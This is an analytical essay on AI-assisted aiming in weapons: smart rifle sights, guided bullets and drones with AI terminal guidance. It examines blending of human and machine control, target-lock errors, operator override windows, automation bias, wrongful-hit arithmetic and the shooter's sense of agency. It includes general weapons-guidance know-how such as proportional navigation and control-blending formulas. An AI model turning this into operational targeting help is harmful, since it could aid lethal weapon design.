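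The people who tested MAXFAS did not use this mode. In their experiments, the motors only made way for voluntary motion, in an attempt to damp the tremor passively (Baechle, 2013, *MAXFAS*). *ARCTiC LawE* (Schnieders, 2016), a thesis on another exoskeleton for pistol training, lists outdated motors among the limitations of Baechle's work and a test of the tremor-cancelling algorithm on people as future work.

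Morelli, Wingard and colleagues report the often-quoted 16–51% cut in arm shake in *Physical Augmentation Concept for Improved Soldier Lethality*, and credit it to the algorithms that filter and estimate tremor. They may be partly right, because even the simpler mode presumably needed the filter to identify which motion to let through. But the figure is not good evidence that motors can actively cancel a person's tremor.

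Morelli and colleagues also report accuracy gains of 28% and 20%, measured by the average distance from the centre of the target. The 28% gain almost certainly came with the device on and the 20% gain after its removal. Popular Science reports a similar pattern, with a 27% gain while people wore MAXFAS and 15% five minutes after they took it off. A later journal article, *MAXFAS* (Baechle, Wetzel and Agrawal, 2016), also calls the improvement after removal "residual". It is not clear why Popular Science's figures are lower.

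Fifteen people wore MAXFAS, most of them inexperienced shooters. Fourteen shot better with it on, and 12 still shot better after taking it off. Schnieders counts 20 participants, so the comparison group that never wore it presumably had only five people. Their shooting got worse, probably because their arms were tired. If MAXFAS had made no difference, there would have been about one chance in 2,000 that at least 14 of the 15 would improve. Practice could still explain some of the improvement, and a comparison group of five is too small to rule that out. Everyone used an airsoft pistol with a laser dot, so soldiers with real pistols and iron sights might benefit less.

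MAXFAS has no information about the target, so if a shooter aims 1° to the left, it helps the shooter aim steadily 1° to the left. AimLock can correct that error because it uses a target. It also needs the target to correct slow wobble, since a wobble of 1.5 cycles a second is about as slow as deliberate aiming and a filter cannot separate the two. The risk is that the machine can have the wrong target.

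### Blending two commands

Roboticists have a simple formula for combining a person's command with a machine's:

output = α × machine command + (1 − α) × human command

The blending weight α runs from 0, where the person has full control, to 1, where the machine does. *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) showed that several existing methods of helping people steer robots were versions of this blending. Most research since then has been on robot arms, such as those for people who have difficulty using their own.

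The makers of AimLock and ZeroMark have not published values of α, and their controllers may work quite differently, but the formula is still useful for comparing their claims. If the machine's command points exactly at the target, the remaining error is (1 − α) times the human error. The Army's goal of a 25% cut in spread corresponds to an α of 0.25. ZeroMark's claim about the 60-foot circle corresponds to an α of about 0.98, because the system would have to reduce a 9-metre miss to about 15 centimetres.

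Suppose a shooter aims at a target 100 metres away but points 1° too far left, which is a miss of 1.75 metres. Another object is 3° to the right of the target. The table shows where the bullet goes, ignoring every other source of error:

| α | Lock on the intended target | Lock on the other object |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.75 m left of target | 1.75 m left of target |
| 0.25 | 1.31 m left | On target |
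| 0.5 | 0.87 m left | 1.75 m right |
| 0.75 | 0.44 m left | 3.5 m right |
| 1 | On target | 5.2 m right, on the other object |

With α at 0.75, the right lock cuts the miss to a quarter. The wrong lock doubles it and sends the bullet towards the other object. The bullet still passes 1.75 metres to the left of that object, through a spot that neither the shooter nor the machine was aiming at. (The hit at 0.25 is a coincidence, because the two errors happen to cancel.)

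A shooter who notices the wrong lock could try to compensate by aiming further left. With α at 0.75, the shooter would have to aim 9° to the left of the target, or about 16 metres. With α at 0.98, the angle would be 147°, which is almost backwards. A shooter using strong correction therefore needs a way to switch it off.

### Working out what the person is aiming at

In SMASH, the soldier picks the target by locking onto it. Many assistive robots instead infer the goal from how the person moves the controls. *Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) describes a method that picks the most probable goal given the movements so far. If the path so far would be a long detour on the way to an object, the person probably doesn't want that object.

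A rifle could use the same method. In the example, the rifle points 1° from the intended target and 4° from the other object. If shooters' aiming errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5°, and both objects are equally likely targets at the start, the software would give the intended target a probability of about 97%. If the other object were still on the right but only 1° from the intended target, that probability would fall to 66%.

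*Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) updates such probabilities at every time step and defines confidence as the gap between the two highest. In the rifle example, that gap shrinks from 93 to 32 percentage points when the objects are close together. A system that raises α with confidence would then help much less, which is sensible because a wrong guess is much more likely.

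Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, use a camera on the robot's wrist to find the possible goals. Their confidence in a goal is

confidence = 0.3 × agreement + 0.7 × e^(−d)

where agreement measures how well the person's command matches a move towards the goal, and d is the robot's distance from it. The value of α rises with confidence up to a maximum of 0.8, so that the person always keeps some control. In a test with 18 people, the system performed as well as one that had the correct list of goals from the start.

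However, a rival system did badly when its list of goals was wrong. The listed objects' probabilities add up to 100% even if the right object is missing. In the rifle example, if foliage hides the intended target and the software detects only the other object, it will give that object a probability of 100%. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) proposes returning control to the person when even the most likely goal explains their input poorly. Under the assumed bell curve, a shooter would point 4° or more away from the intended target less than 1% of the time, so the system should hand back control.

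Researchers have since tried several other ways of setting α. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) trains one neural network to infer the goal and set α together. *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) adds a measure of confidence in the machine's ability, since a robot can identify the right goal and still be bad at reaching it. In *BlenDAgger* (2026), the machine's share of control falls when the person pushes hard on the controls or moves in a different direction. The share changes gradually to give the person time to react.

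Disagreement would be difficult to use in this way on a rifle. Someone who steers a robot arm away from the predicted cup probably wants a different cup, but a shooter who points away from the predicted drone may be making the error the machine is there to correct. A rifle that gave way whenever the shooter's aim differed from its prediction would help the worst shooters least, while one that never gave way would override a shooter who had deliberately turned to another target.

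Designers also have to decide what the machine does when the person does nothing. In two of the methods that *SAPS* (2026) describes, a person who gives input either takes over completely or shares control equally, but without human input α goes to 1 and the machine has full control. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025), the machine changes the direction of a robot arm's movement, but the arm moves only while the person is using the joystick. The second rule looks much safer for a weapon, because a wounded or distracted soldier who let go of the controls would not hand over the aim to the machine.

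The α people prefer depends on the task and on whether the robot's prediction is right. Dragan and Srinivasa found that users wanted strong assistance on tasks that were very hard to do alone, but weak assistance when the robot's prediction was wrong. Shooting down a drone is very hard, so a shooter would probably want strong assistance, but weak assistance if the weapon locked onto the wrong target. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (2021) adds that users often lose control authority when the robot is highly confident, which is a serious problem if that confidence is misplaced.

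Showing the user what the machine has inferred may help. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) compares a display that boxes only the most likely object with one that boxes every candidate and gives each a confidence score. A soldier could probably read the first faster, but only the second would show that someone else had scored almost as high as the person selected.

### Bullets that steer

Trigger gating and motors cannot correct for a target that moves after the bullet has left the barrel. In 2008 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme called EXACTO to develop a .50-calibre bullet that could change course in flight. The bullet used a real-time optical guidance system tied to the rifle's optics. In tests in 2014, testers deliberately aimed the rifle away from the target so the bullet had to correct its path. In February 2015 an experienced shooter hit a moving target several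 times, and a novice hit it too. DARPA has kept secret how the bullet changes direction, and there is no sign that soldiers ever received it.

Guidance helps most at long range. If a bullet averages 600 metres per second (an illustrative figure), it takes 2.5 seconds to travel 1,500 metres. A target who starts walking at 1.5 metres per second just after the shot moves nearly 4 metres in that time, so an ordinary bullet would miss, but a guided one might still hit. In principle, the shooter could also use those seconds to call off the shot by steering the bullet into the ground, but DARPA has not said whether EXACTO allowed that.

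### Drones that fly the last stretch

A pilot normally flies a one-way attack drone by watching its video feed over a radio link. The link is most likely to fail near the target, where there may be jammers and the drone has to fly low. From an antenna near the ground, the radio horizon is about 41 kilometres for a drone flying at 100 metres, but only 13 kilometres for one at 10 metres.

With terminal guidance, the pilot marks the target before losing the link, and the software then tracks it and steers towards it. A common steering rule, which missiles have used for decades, is proportional navigation:

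sideways acceleration = N × V × ω

Here V is the speed at which the drone is closing on the target, ω is again the turn rate of the line of sight, and N is a constant, usually between 3 and 5. If a drone is closing at 25 metres per second on a vehicle that is 100 metres ahead and crossing at 10 metres per second, ω is 0.1 radians per second. With N at 3, the drone accelerates sideways at 7.5 metres per second squared. As the drone settles onto a collision course, ω falls towards zero and the drone stops turning.

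In the blending formula, α goes from 0 to 1 when the software takes over. The machine doesn't need to infer the goal, because the pilot has marked it. The main risk is that the lock slips off the target. The target grows tenfold in the picture as the drone closes from 100 metres to 10, and smoke, trees or a similar vehicle can disrupt the tracking. If the radio link has already failed, the pilot cannot correct the mistake and may never learn of it.

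AI terminal guidance is now cheap. *Price of record-breaking Ukraine AI FPV drone slashed to $500* (Amir, 2026) describes the Vyriy 15, a $500-class Ukrainian drone that has it. The drone reportedly hit Russian logistics 110 kilometres away. *Без GPS и постоянной связи* ("Without GPS or constant communication"), a September 2026 article by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, describes AI that helps drones and missiles recognise targets and correct their routes under jamming.

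How often these drones hit their targets is much less clear. No independent count of hits, misses and lost locks in Ukraine appears to be public, and one successful strike is little evidence of the failure rate. Even a published hit rate would be hard to interpret without knowing whether it was per drone launched or per target marked. The first includes drones that crashed or lost their link before the pilot found a target, so the second would be a much better measure of how well the guidance works.

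Ukraine also counters jamming with fibre-optic drones. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that these now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The cable also lets the pilot watch and steer the drone until impact, so the pilot can turn it away at the last moment if the target proves to be a civilian.

### What the operator can override

None of the makers appears to have published an override time, so the last column gives the time available to the operator:

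| Design | How the operator can intervene | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| AimLock | Hold fire | Until the shot |
| ZeroMark | Switch correction on or off with a pad near the muzzle, or hold fire | Until the shot |
| MAXFAS | Move the arm deliberately, or hold fire | Until the shot |
| EXACTO | Hold fire; steering the bullet away may also be possible | Until the shot, or perhaps a few seconds after it |
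| Drone on a radio link | Steer away or cancel, if the software allows it | Until the link fails |
| Drone on a cable | Steer away or cancel, if the software allows it | Until impact, unless the cable breaks |

Axios called the response to ZeroMark's pad "snappy" but did not time it. The shooter's reaction may be slower. People need about a quarter of a second to react to something they see, and longer to judge that a rifle is turning towards the wrong object. If the motors move the barrel while the shooter is already squeezing the trigger, the bullet may leave the barrel before the shooter can stop. At 850 metres per second, it travels more than 200 metres in a quarter of a second.

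A drone pilot usually has more time, provided the link holds. A drone that takes control 300 metres from a target vehicle and flies at 25 metres per second needs 12 seconds to reach it. If a child runs up to the vehicle after six seconds, a pilot connected to the drone by cable can still turn it away, but a pilot who has lost the radio link can neither see the child nor redirect the drone.

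## Does better aim mean fewer people wrongly shot?

A bullet can hit the wrong person because of an aiming error or a choosing error. In an aiming error, the shot misses the chosen target and may hit a bystander. In a choosing error, the shooter targets someone they should not, such as a civilian or a friendly soldier. Aim correction reduces aiming errors. Unless it also changes how people choose targets, choosing errors remain and are more likely to end in a hit.

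In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. More accurate missiles could not have saved them, because the ship hit the aircraft its crew had chosen. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) recounts that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

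### A thousand shots

Suppose soldiers fire 1,000 shots, and with 50 of them (5%) they aim at the wrong people. Ordinary sights give each shot a 0.3 chance of hitting whoever the soldier aims at, and corrected aim raises that to 0.8. (All these numbers are illustrative.)

| | Hit probability 0.3 | Hit probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful hits | 15 | 40 |
| Rightful hits | 285 | 760 |
| Misses | 700 | 200 |

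Better aim multiplies rightful and wrongful hits by the same factor, so both columns have one wrongful hit for every 19 rightful ones. But better aim adds 25 wrongful hits.

The table leaves out bystanders hit by stray rounds. If w is the share of shots aimed at the wrong people, p is the hit probability and s is the chance that a miss hits a bystander, then

people wrongly shot = shots × [w × p + s × (1 − p)]

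If s, the chance that a stray round hits a bystander, is 1%, better aim raises the number of people wrongly shot from 22 to 42. If s is 10%, better aim lowers it from 85 to 60. Aim makes no difference when s equals w, the chance that a soldier picks the wrong target, which is 5% here. So for a fixed number of shots, better aim reduces the number of people wrongly shot only where s is greater than w. That could be true in a crowded market, but it is much less likely in open country.

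However, soldiers who hit more often don't need to fire as much. With a hit probability of 0.8, they need only 375 shots to make the original 285 rightful hits. Those shots still produce 15 wrongful hits from choosing the wrong target, but misses fall by almost 90%, from 700 to 75.

Soldiers also tend to fire more than once at the same target. If better aim raises the chance of a hit from 30% to 80% per shot, the chance of at least one hit in three shots rises less, from 66% to 99%. But better aim also prevents most first-shot misses, which give a wrongly chosen person a moment to take cover or shout and give the soldier another look.

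The trade-off is better when the targets are drones. Shooting down the wrong drone usually destroys only property, so the reduction in stray bullets is almost entirely a benefit.

### What happens if the aid changes the choice

The 5% figure may not stay the same once soldiers have a better sight. Here are some ways it could change, again with made-up numbers:

| Change in behaviour | Shots | Aimed at wrong people | Hit probability | Wrongful hits | Rightful hits per wrongful hit |
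|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 5% | 0.8 | 40 | 19 |
| Soldiers fire sooner | 1,000 | 10% | 0.8 | 80 | 9 |
| Soldiers fire from further away | 1,000 | 8% | 0.6 | 48 | 11.5 |
| Soldiers add 400 shots at less certain targets, 20% of them wrong | 1,400 | 9.3% | 0.8 | 104 | 9.8 |
| Soldiers take longer to look | 1,000 | 2% | 0.8 | 16 | 49 |

Range is a particular worry because an object in someone's hands looks half as wide at twice the distance. Magnification helps, but a sight can still let a soldier hit people who are too far away to identify.

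Even a careful soldier has some reason to accept less certain targets. Suppose hitting an enemy is worth B, hitting the wrong person costs C, and firing costs k whether or not the shot hits, because it gives away the soldier's position. If q is the soldier's confidence that the target is an enemy, firing is worthwhile when

q > (C + k/p) / (B + C)

With B = 1, C = 3 and k = 0.1, the required confidence falls from 83% to 78% as p, the chance of a hit, rises from 0.3 to 0.8. When most shots miss, firing at a doubtful target is often not worth the exposure. Better aim weakens that reason to hold fire. The law does not let soldiers make this trade-off with civilian lives, but the incentive exists anyway. However, a soldier who is sure of hitting can risk waiting for a better look, an effect the formula does not include. It is hard to predict which effect is stronger.

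People also seem more willing to kill someone when they don't know who that person is. In *What I don't know can hurt you*, Danielson, Conway and Vonasch asked 2,204 people, across five experiments, whether a pilot should bomb a dangerous enemy if the bomb would also kill a bystander. According to Scimex's *Unidentified bystanders in warzones are seen as guilty until proven innocent* (2024), about one in four Americans supported the strike when the bystander was a civilian, but 53% did when the bystander was unidentified. People apparently assumed that the stranger was an enemy. These were opinions about a bombing dilemma, and soldiers with rifles have training and rules of engagement, so the effect on real decisions to shoot could be much smaller.

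### Experiments on friend and enemy

A good test would give the same soldiers the same mix of targets with an ordinary sight and with a gated or motorised one, and count the friendly targets they shoot at with each. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. The existing experiments test aids that identify or highlight targets but don't correct the aim.

The study with the setup most like a rifle sight is Kogler (2003), *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability on Infantry*. In it, 12 military police soldiers fired live rounds from M16A2 rifles at pop-up targets 75 to 200 metres away. Each run had ten enemy targets and five friendly ones in different camouflage. Soldiers could press a switch on the rifle to query a target and hear "friend" or "unknown" through a headset. Tinted goggles darkened the scene, at most to roughly the light level at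 dusk.

The soldiers shot at an average of 3.4 of the five friendly targets when they wore the darkest goggles and had no aid. With an aid that recognised every friendly target, they shot at none of the 180 they saw across all the light levels. Another version recognised only three in five friendly targets and returned "unknown" for the rest. The soldiers knew its reliability, but in the dark they trusted it more than their own eyes and shot at friendly targets it had failed to recognise.

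This made some sense, because 10 of the 12 "unknown" answers in each run with the weaker aid were for enemies. A soldier who shot at every "unknown" would be right five times out of six. The aid also didn't slow the soldiers down. They took 3.3 seconds to fire at an enemy with it and 3.4 seconds without it, and missed about one enemy in ten either way.

Kogler used real rifles and realistic distances, which is rare in this research. But the aid showed soldiers which side a target was on, which smart sights generally do not do. The range also had no civilians. Ordinary civilians carry no transponder, so a real system of this kind would label them "unknown" too.

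Wang, Jamieson and Hollands studied the same problem in simulation for Canada's defence research agency. Bryant (2009) summarises the work in *Combat Identification (15au)*. The researchers separated how well people could tell enemies from friends (sensitivity) from how ready they were to shoot (response bias). They could calculate the best response bias from the known mix of friends and enemies and the known rewards and penalties. They then compared it with people's actual bias to see whether people relied on the aid too much or too little.

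A small calculation shows why people find this difficult. If half the targets are friendly and the aid recognises a fraction r of them, then

chance that an "unknown" target is an enemy = 1 / (2 − r)

That is 71% when r is 0.6 and 91% when r is 0.9. The same answer from the aid can therefore justify very different amounts of confidence. In the Canadian experiments, people struggled to estimate the aid's reliability, and their trust matched it poorly. Once the experimenters told them the true figure, they relied on the aid appropriately.

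So people who use a sight need to know how often it is wrong, but they may not be able to find out. In Motherboard's *Can soldiers trust guns that tell them where to shoot*, Jamieson said that people regard the reliability of such systems as sensitive and don't want to disclose it. His team instead tried to work out how reliable an aid would need to be to help soldiers.

### Boxes around people

Smart sights draw boxes around possible targets, and *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022) tested a similar display. Forty soldiers in virtual-reality headsets guarded an entry point while a figure in friendly or enemy camouflage walked towards them through a crowd of civilians. The soldiers had to decide whether to shoot the figure or let it pass. In some rounds, the display marked the figure with a yellow box or a soft glow, but it also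 wrongly marked about a third of the civilians.

The markings had little effect on whether soldiers confused friend and enemy. The error rates were high with or without them, at 31% for friendly figures and 15% for enemies. Since half the figures were friendly, about 27% of the decisions to shoot were mistakes, far above the 5% in the thousand-shot example. (The experimenters made some of the camouflage almost impossible to tell apart, so 27% is no estimate for real combat.)

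This is mildly reassuring about boxes. However, the soldiers pressed buttons on hand controllers, had around 16 to 22 seconds before the figure reached them, and knew that the box did not indicate which side the figure was on. A soldier who believes that a box means "enemy" could well behave differently.

Expectations seem to matter a little. Bryant also describes an experiment in which 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village. The reservists mistook friendly or neutral figures for enemies marginally more often when their instructions warned of a general threat. A weapon sight that draws a box around someone might act as a similar warning.

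How readily the software marks objects as targets could also matter. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias of an Automated Target Recognition System on Trust and Reliance Behavior* tested an aid for detecting underwater mines and varied how often it raised false alarms. People who did not know this apparently shifted their own threshold for reporting a mine along with the aid's. When the aid gave many false alarms, they distinguished mines from other objects worse than with no aid. Searching for mines on a screen is very different from aiming a rifle, but the mechanism could be the same if a sight boxes every moving shape.

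### When people follow bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. Two recent experiments give very different impressions of how strong it is.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found that people often trusted an AI's advice too much. In their first experiment, 135 people saw a rapid series of images marked as enemy or civilian, then had to remember how one of the images had been marked. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the person decided whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58.3% of the time and their decision about killing 61.9% of the time. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%, only slightly better than guessing.

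Kahn and colleagues found much less. In May 2025 they gave 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point pictures of aircraft to classify as friendly or hostile, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. The cadets then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. On the easier pictures, they followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for 702 civilians of similar age and education. (The civilians came from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults, which the same research programme reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).)

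Those percentages make the bias look smaller than it was because they include trials in which the AI was right. In trials where it was wrong, the adjusted rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians. Both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, although some participants may have been confident in their first answer.

The difference between the two experiments probably has a lot to do with what people could check. On the easier aircraft pictures, people could compare the wings and tail with a guide. In the missile task, the marks had already disappeared, so people could compare the robot's answer only with an unreliable memory. Kogler's soldiers also fit this pattern, relying on the aid most when they could see least. If this explanation is right, a sight's suggestions will have the most influence at long range, in poor light and when the shooter is rushed, which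 is also when the software's camera is likely to perform poorly.

Neither task involved aiming a weapon, and a sight doesn't argue with its user as the robot did. A soldier in combat also has a higher workload than someone taking a survey. In a 2026 report from the US Army's aeromedical laboratory, USAARL, people complied with automation more when their workload was higher, and their stated trust poorly predicted how they used it. The report's tasks came from aviation, so the size of the effect may be different with weapon sights.

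Makers advertise that smart sights compensate for fatigue. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a 2025 study of people looking for undersea threats, found that automatic cues kept detection from getting worse as people tired, but that tired people became more confident in their false alarms. A gate may hold a tired soldier's shot until the aim is right, but it cannot restore the soldier's doubt about whether the target is the right one.

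### Errors the aid adds

If the lock jumps to another person, the shot can hit someone nobody chose, which is a separate error from aiming badly or choosing the wrong target. Suppose this happens in 1% of the 1,000 shots, and the lock always lands on someone the soldiers should not shoot. At a hit probability of 0.8, that adds eight wrongful hits to the roughly 40 from choosing errors. With a gated trigger, the soldier still has to point the rifle at that person, but motors can turn the barrel by themselves.

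A gate can also withhold a shot that the soldier needs. If it never released 100 of the 950 rightful shots, soldiers would hit 80 fewer enemies, and some of those enemies might go on to kill the soldiers or the civilians the soldiers were protecting. A count of wrongful hits would not include these deaths. But waiting for the gate to release a shot can also give soldiers time to notice that they have chosen the wrong target. If they caught one mistake in five this way, wrongful hits would drop from 40 to 32.

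The effect on unaided skill is harder to judge. Shooters learn trigger control partly by seeing what happens when they get it wrong, and a gate prevents many of those shots. A soldier who trained mostly with one could shoot worse than before when the battery dies. In the thousand-shot example, a fall in unaided hit probability from 0.3 to 0.2 would add 100 stray rounds. But most people who tried the MAXFAS exoskeleton still shot better just after taking it off, so some aids may teach good habits. Apparently no one has studied soldiers who have used a smart sight for years.

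### The case for precision, and the reply

The humanitarian case for these weapons is that fewer bullets go astray, and that a single accurate shot can replace a burst of machine-gun fire or an air strike. Operators may also find it easier to hold fire until the target is clear if their first shot is likely to hit. These claims are plausible. In a crowded place, the reduction in stray rounds alone could outweigh the extra hits on people wrongly chosen as targets.

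The reply is that soldiers and their commanders will use force more often once it is easier to hit. The formula gives a rough idea of how much more firing would cancel the benefit. If a stray round has a 10% chance of hitting a bystander, soldiers with the better sight could fire about 1,400 shots before wrongly shooting as many people as they previously did with 1,000. If the chance is only 1%, they would have to cut their fire to about 520 shots to avoid wrongly shooting more people than before. They would still hit about 400 enemies, up from 285, so the sight would be useful even with that restraint.

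Friendly-fire records do not settle whether better aim means fewer people wrongly shot. Kogler reports that friendly fire caused about 2% of American casualties in the world wars and 3% in Korea and Vietnam, and killed 35 Americans in the 1991 Gulf War. Some people blamed the later increase on more lethal weapons, and others on better reporting. Friendly fire's share of casualties can also rise because the enemy inflicts fewer, even if soldiers make the same number of mistakes. Kogler still concludes that friendly fire would continue if weapons became more lethal without better identification.

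American drone strikes are a closer comparison in one respect, because they combine accurate weapons with difficult choices. Holbrook and colleagues note that official reports acknowledge hundreds of civilian deaths from the strikes, while independent estimates reach the low thousands. They think most of these deaths were unintended and resulted partly from human cognitive biases. A defender of precision can argue that ordinary bombing of the same places would have killed more people, but a critic can reply that many of those places would not have been attacked at all without drones.

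A smart rifle's effect on bystanders also depends on what it replaces. It will probably spare some if soldiers use it instead of firing a machine gun down a busy street. But if they would otherwise have held their fire, the rifle prevents no stray rounds, and every person they wrongly hit is an additional casualty.

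## Does the operator still feel that the shot is theirs?

Psychologists use the term "sense of agency" for the feeling of having caused and controlled an action. This feeling doesn't always match the control a person actually had. A soldier could feel that a shot was theirs when motors did most of the aiming, or feel that the rifle fired by itself even though they chose the target and held down the trigger. If aim correction weakens the sense of agency, soldiers might take less care over whom they shoot. Nobody seems to have measured the sense of agency in people firing smart rifles, so the evidence comes from studies of computer pointers, robot arms and simulated drone strikes.

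### Where the feeling comes from

According to the comparator theory, the brain predicts the result of each movement and compares the prediction with what the person senses. If the two match, the person feels that they caused the result. A mismatch weakens that feeling, and a large enough one removes it. A shooter who swings a rifle to the left expects the barrel to go left, so a motor that pushes it back should make the movement feel less like the shooter's own.

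This can't be the whole explanation, because people sometimes feel control over movements they didn't make. *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015) describes an experiment in which people stood still in front of a mirror while a helper behind them reached forward. When they heard each movement announced in advance, they reported some control over the helper's hands. A rival theory holds that people infer agency after an event when it matches what they had in mind. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) reports growing agreement that the clues described by both theories contribute, and that the more reliable kind may count for more.

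Researchers also separate the feeling of agency, which is immediate and barely conscious, from the judgement of agency, which a person forms by thinking about what happened. *From Freedom From to Freedom To* gives the example of a man in a firing squad. He knows whether he pulled the trigger, but not whether his rifle held a live round or the customary blank, or whether his bullet hit.

### Two ways to measure it

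Experimenters use questionnaires to capture the judgement, asking people how far they felt in control or felt that they caused what they saw. The answers are easy to interpret, but they can be biased because people like to take credit for good results and avoid blame for bad ones.

The other measure uses a quirk of time perception. When people act voluntarily, they tend to perceive the action and its effect as closer together than they were. When something else moves their finger, they tend to perceive them as further apart. Experimenters therefore have people press a key, play a beep a fraction of a second later and ask how long the gap was:

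interval error = estimated gap − actual gap

If the gap is 400 milliseconds and the person guesses 380, the error is −20 milliseconds. A lower error indicates a stronger feeling of agency.

*I did that! Measuring Users’ Experience of Agency in their own Actions* (Coyle, Moore and colleagues, 2012) used a version of this test with a fast-moving clock hand. The 18 participants perceived a key press and the beep it caused as 43 milliseconds closer together than they were. When they tapped their own arm instead, they perceived the tap and the beep as 109 milliseconds closer together. The way a person gives a command can therefore change their sense of agency even when the machine doesn't help.

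The method works best for gaps of less than a second. It could suit a trigger pull followed by an immediate shot, but probably not a release delayed by two minutes.

### A pointer that is drawn to its target

In their second experiment, Coyle and colleagues had 24 people move a mouse pointer from the middle of a screen to a target on the left or right, whichever they chose. Software pulled the pointer towards the nearest target, as if by gravity, with a strength of 0, 3, 6 or 9. Hitting the target caused a beep 150, 400 or 700 milliseconds later, and people estimated the delay. Each person did this 36 times at each level of help.

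| Help | Strength | Average interval error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −16.8 ms |
| Mild | 3 | −16.3 ms |
| Medium | 6 | 9.9 ms |
| High | 9 | 4.5 ms |

People kept their sense of agency with mild help, but it dropped with medium help. Their comments suggested that they noticed even the mild help, so it didn't have to be hidden to preserve that sense. Agency fell no further with high help, even though the pointer continued to the target if the person stopped moving the mouse.

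Coyle and colleagues suggest that there may be a tipping point, below which a machine can help without reducing the user's sense of agency. The evidence for a tipping point is fairly thin. The overall difference between the four levels of assistance was only just significant (p = 0.05), and the only neighbouring levels that differed significantly were mild and medium. The errors also varied a lot, with standard deviations of 71 to 86 milliseconds. A gradual decline could have produced similar figures by chance.

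The person's intention was also very easy to infer because the targets were on opposite sides of the screen, so the software almost never pulled towards the wrong one. The task was much more like aiming at a single drone in an empty sky than at one of three people in a doorway, where a wrong guess is more likely and more serious.

### A robot arm that takes a larger share

Collier and colleagues varied the machine's share of control by setting the blending weight α to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Their 24 participants used a joystick to steer a robot arm towards a can. After each attempt, they rated statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm."

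As α rose, the arm took shorter paths and people felt less agency. Felt agency and path length had a correlation of 0.52, so people who felt more in control tended to take longer paths. But some attempts at high α were almost perfectly direct and still got an agency score above neutral.

People could usually tell two weights apart if they differed by 0.2 or more, but at a difference of 0.1 most said the weights were equal. If the same threshold applied to rifles, shooters would just about notice the correction the Army wanted from AimLock (an α of 0.25) and would easily notice the 0.98 that ZeroMark's claim implies. But a joystick and a slow robot arm feel nothing like a rifle, so the threshold for rifles could be quite different.

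When participants could set α themselves with a dial, their average setting was near 0.5 in just over half of the attempts. This is weak evidence of what they wanted, because the dial started at 0.5 and may have biased them towards that value. In two-thirds of attempts, they did not change the setting during the attempt. They chose full machine control over direction in about a fifth of attempts and full human control in about a twentieth.

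### The disagreement angle

A robot can't stop every second to hand its user a questionnaire. Collier and colleagues therefore propose a measure that a computer could calculate continuously, the angle between the direction the person commands and the direction the machine actually moves:

disagreement angle = arctan2(|output × human command|, output · human command)

The first term is large when the two directions are at right angles, and the second when they line up. Suppose a person pushes the joystick straight ahead while the machine's command points 40° to the left. If the commands are equally strong and α is 0.5, the arm moves in a direction 20° to the left, so the disagreement angle is 20°.

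In the experiment, larger angles went with lower agency scores, which fits the comparator theory if people expect the arm to go exactly where they push it. But a higher α tends to produce larger angles, so the angle may add little to what α already predicts. Collier and colleagues think the angle captures the immediate feeling of agency, but they compared it with a questionnaire, which records the judgement of agency instead.

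On a motor-moved rifle, the disagreement angle would be how far the motors turn the barrel. This angle alone cannot distinguish a useful correction from a wrong lock. With α at 0.75, a shooter who points 4° away from a drone would get a 3° correction. A shooter who points 1° from the right target would also get a 3° correction if the system had locked onto another object 4° from the shooter's aim.

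Rifle corrections are also small. Limerick and colleagues cite an experiment in which people attributed a cursor's movement to someone else once it deviated from their joystick movement by more than 50°. Cursor deviations and rifle corrections aren't directly comparable, and a shooter may notice a stock moving against the shoulder more easily than a cursor moving on a screen. Still, a 3° correction shifts a bullet's impact by more than 5 metres at 100 metres. The shooter might feel that the shot was theirs even though the correction changed who was hit.

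The measure wouldn't work for the other main designs. A trigger gate doesn't turn the barrel, so the angle is always zero, however long the soldier waits. Once a drone has taken over its final approach, there is usually no human command to compare with its movement.

### When ignoring commands makes people feel more in control

More help does not always reduce a person's sense of agency. Wen and colleagues had 17 students steer a moving dot into a square with the left and right arrow keys. The dot responded after a delay of 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds. In half the trials, once the dot was heading roughly the right way, the computer ignored any key press that would have turned it away from the square. The students did not know about this help.

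At the two longer delays, participants rated their control higher and reached the square sooner when the computer ignored some of their commands. Wen and colleagues conclude that when people can't easily match each action to its result, they judge their control by how well they are doing. Wen and colleagues also cite research in which people's sense of control rose with their performance even when they knew that something else had caused the improvement.

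A trigger gate works similarly, because it holds back shots that would miss. A soldier who starts hitting drones may well feel more in control, and may credit their own marksmanship for some of the hits. That could be dangerous if the soldier then switches off the gate and expects to shoot as well without it.

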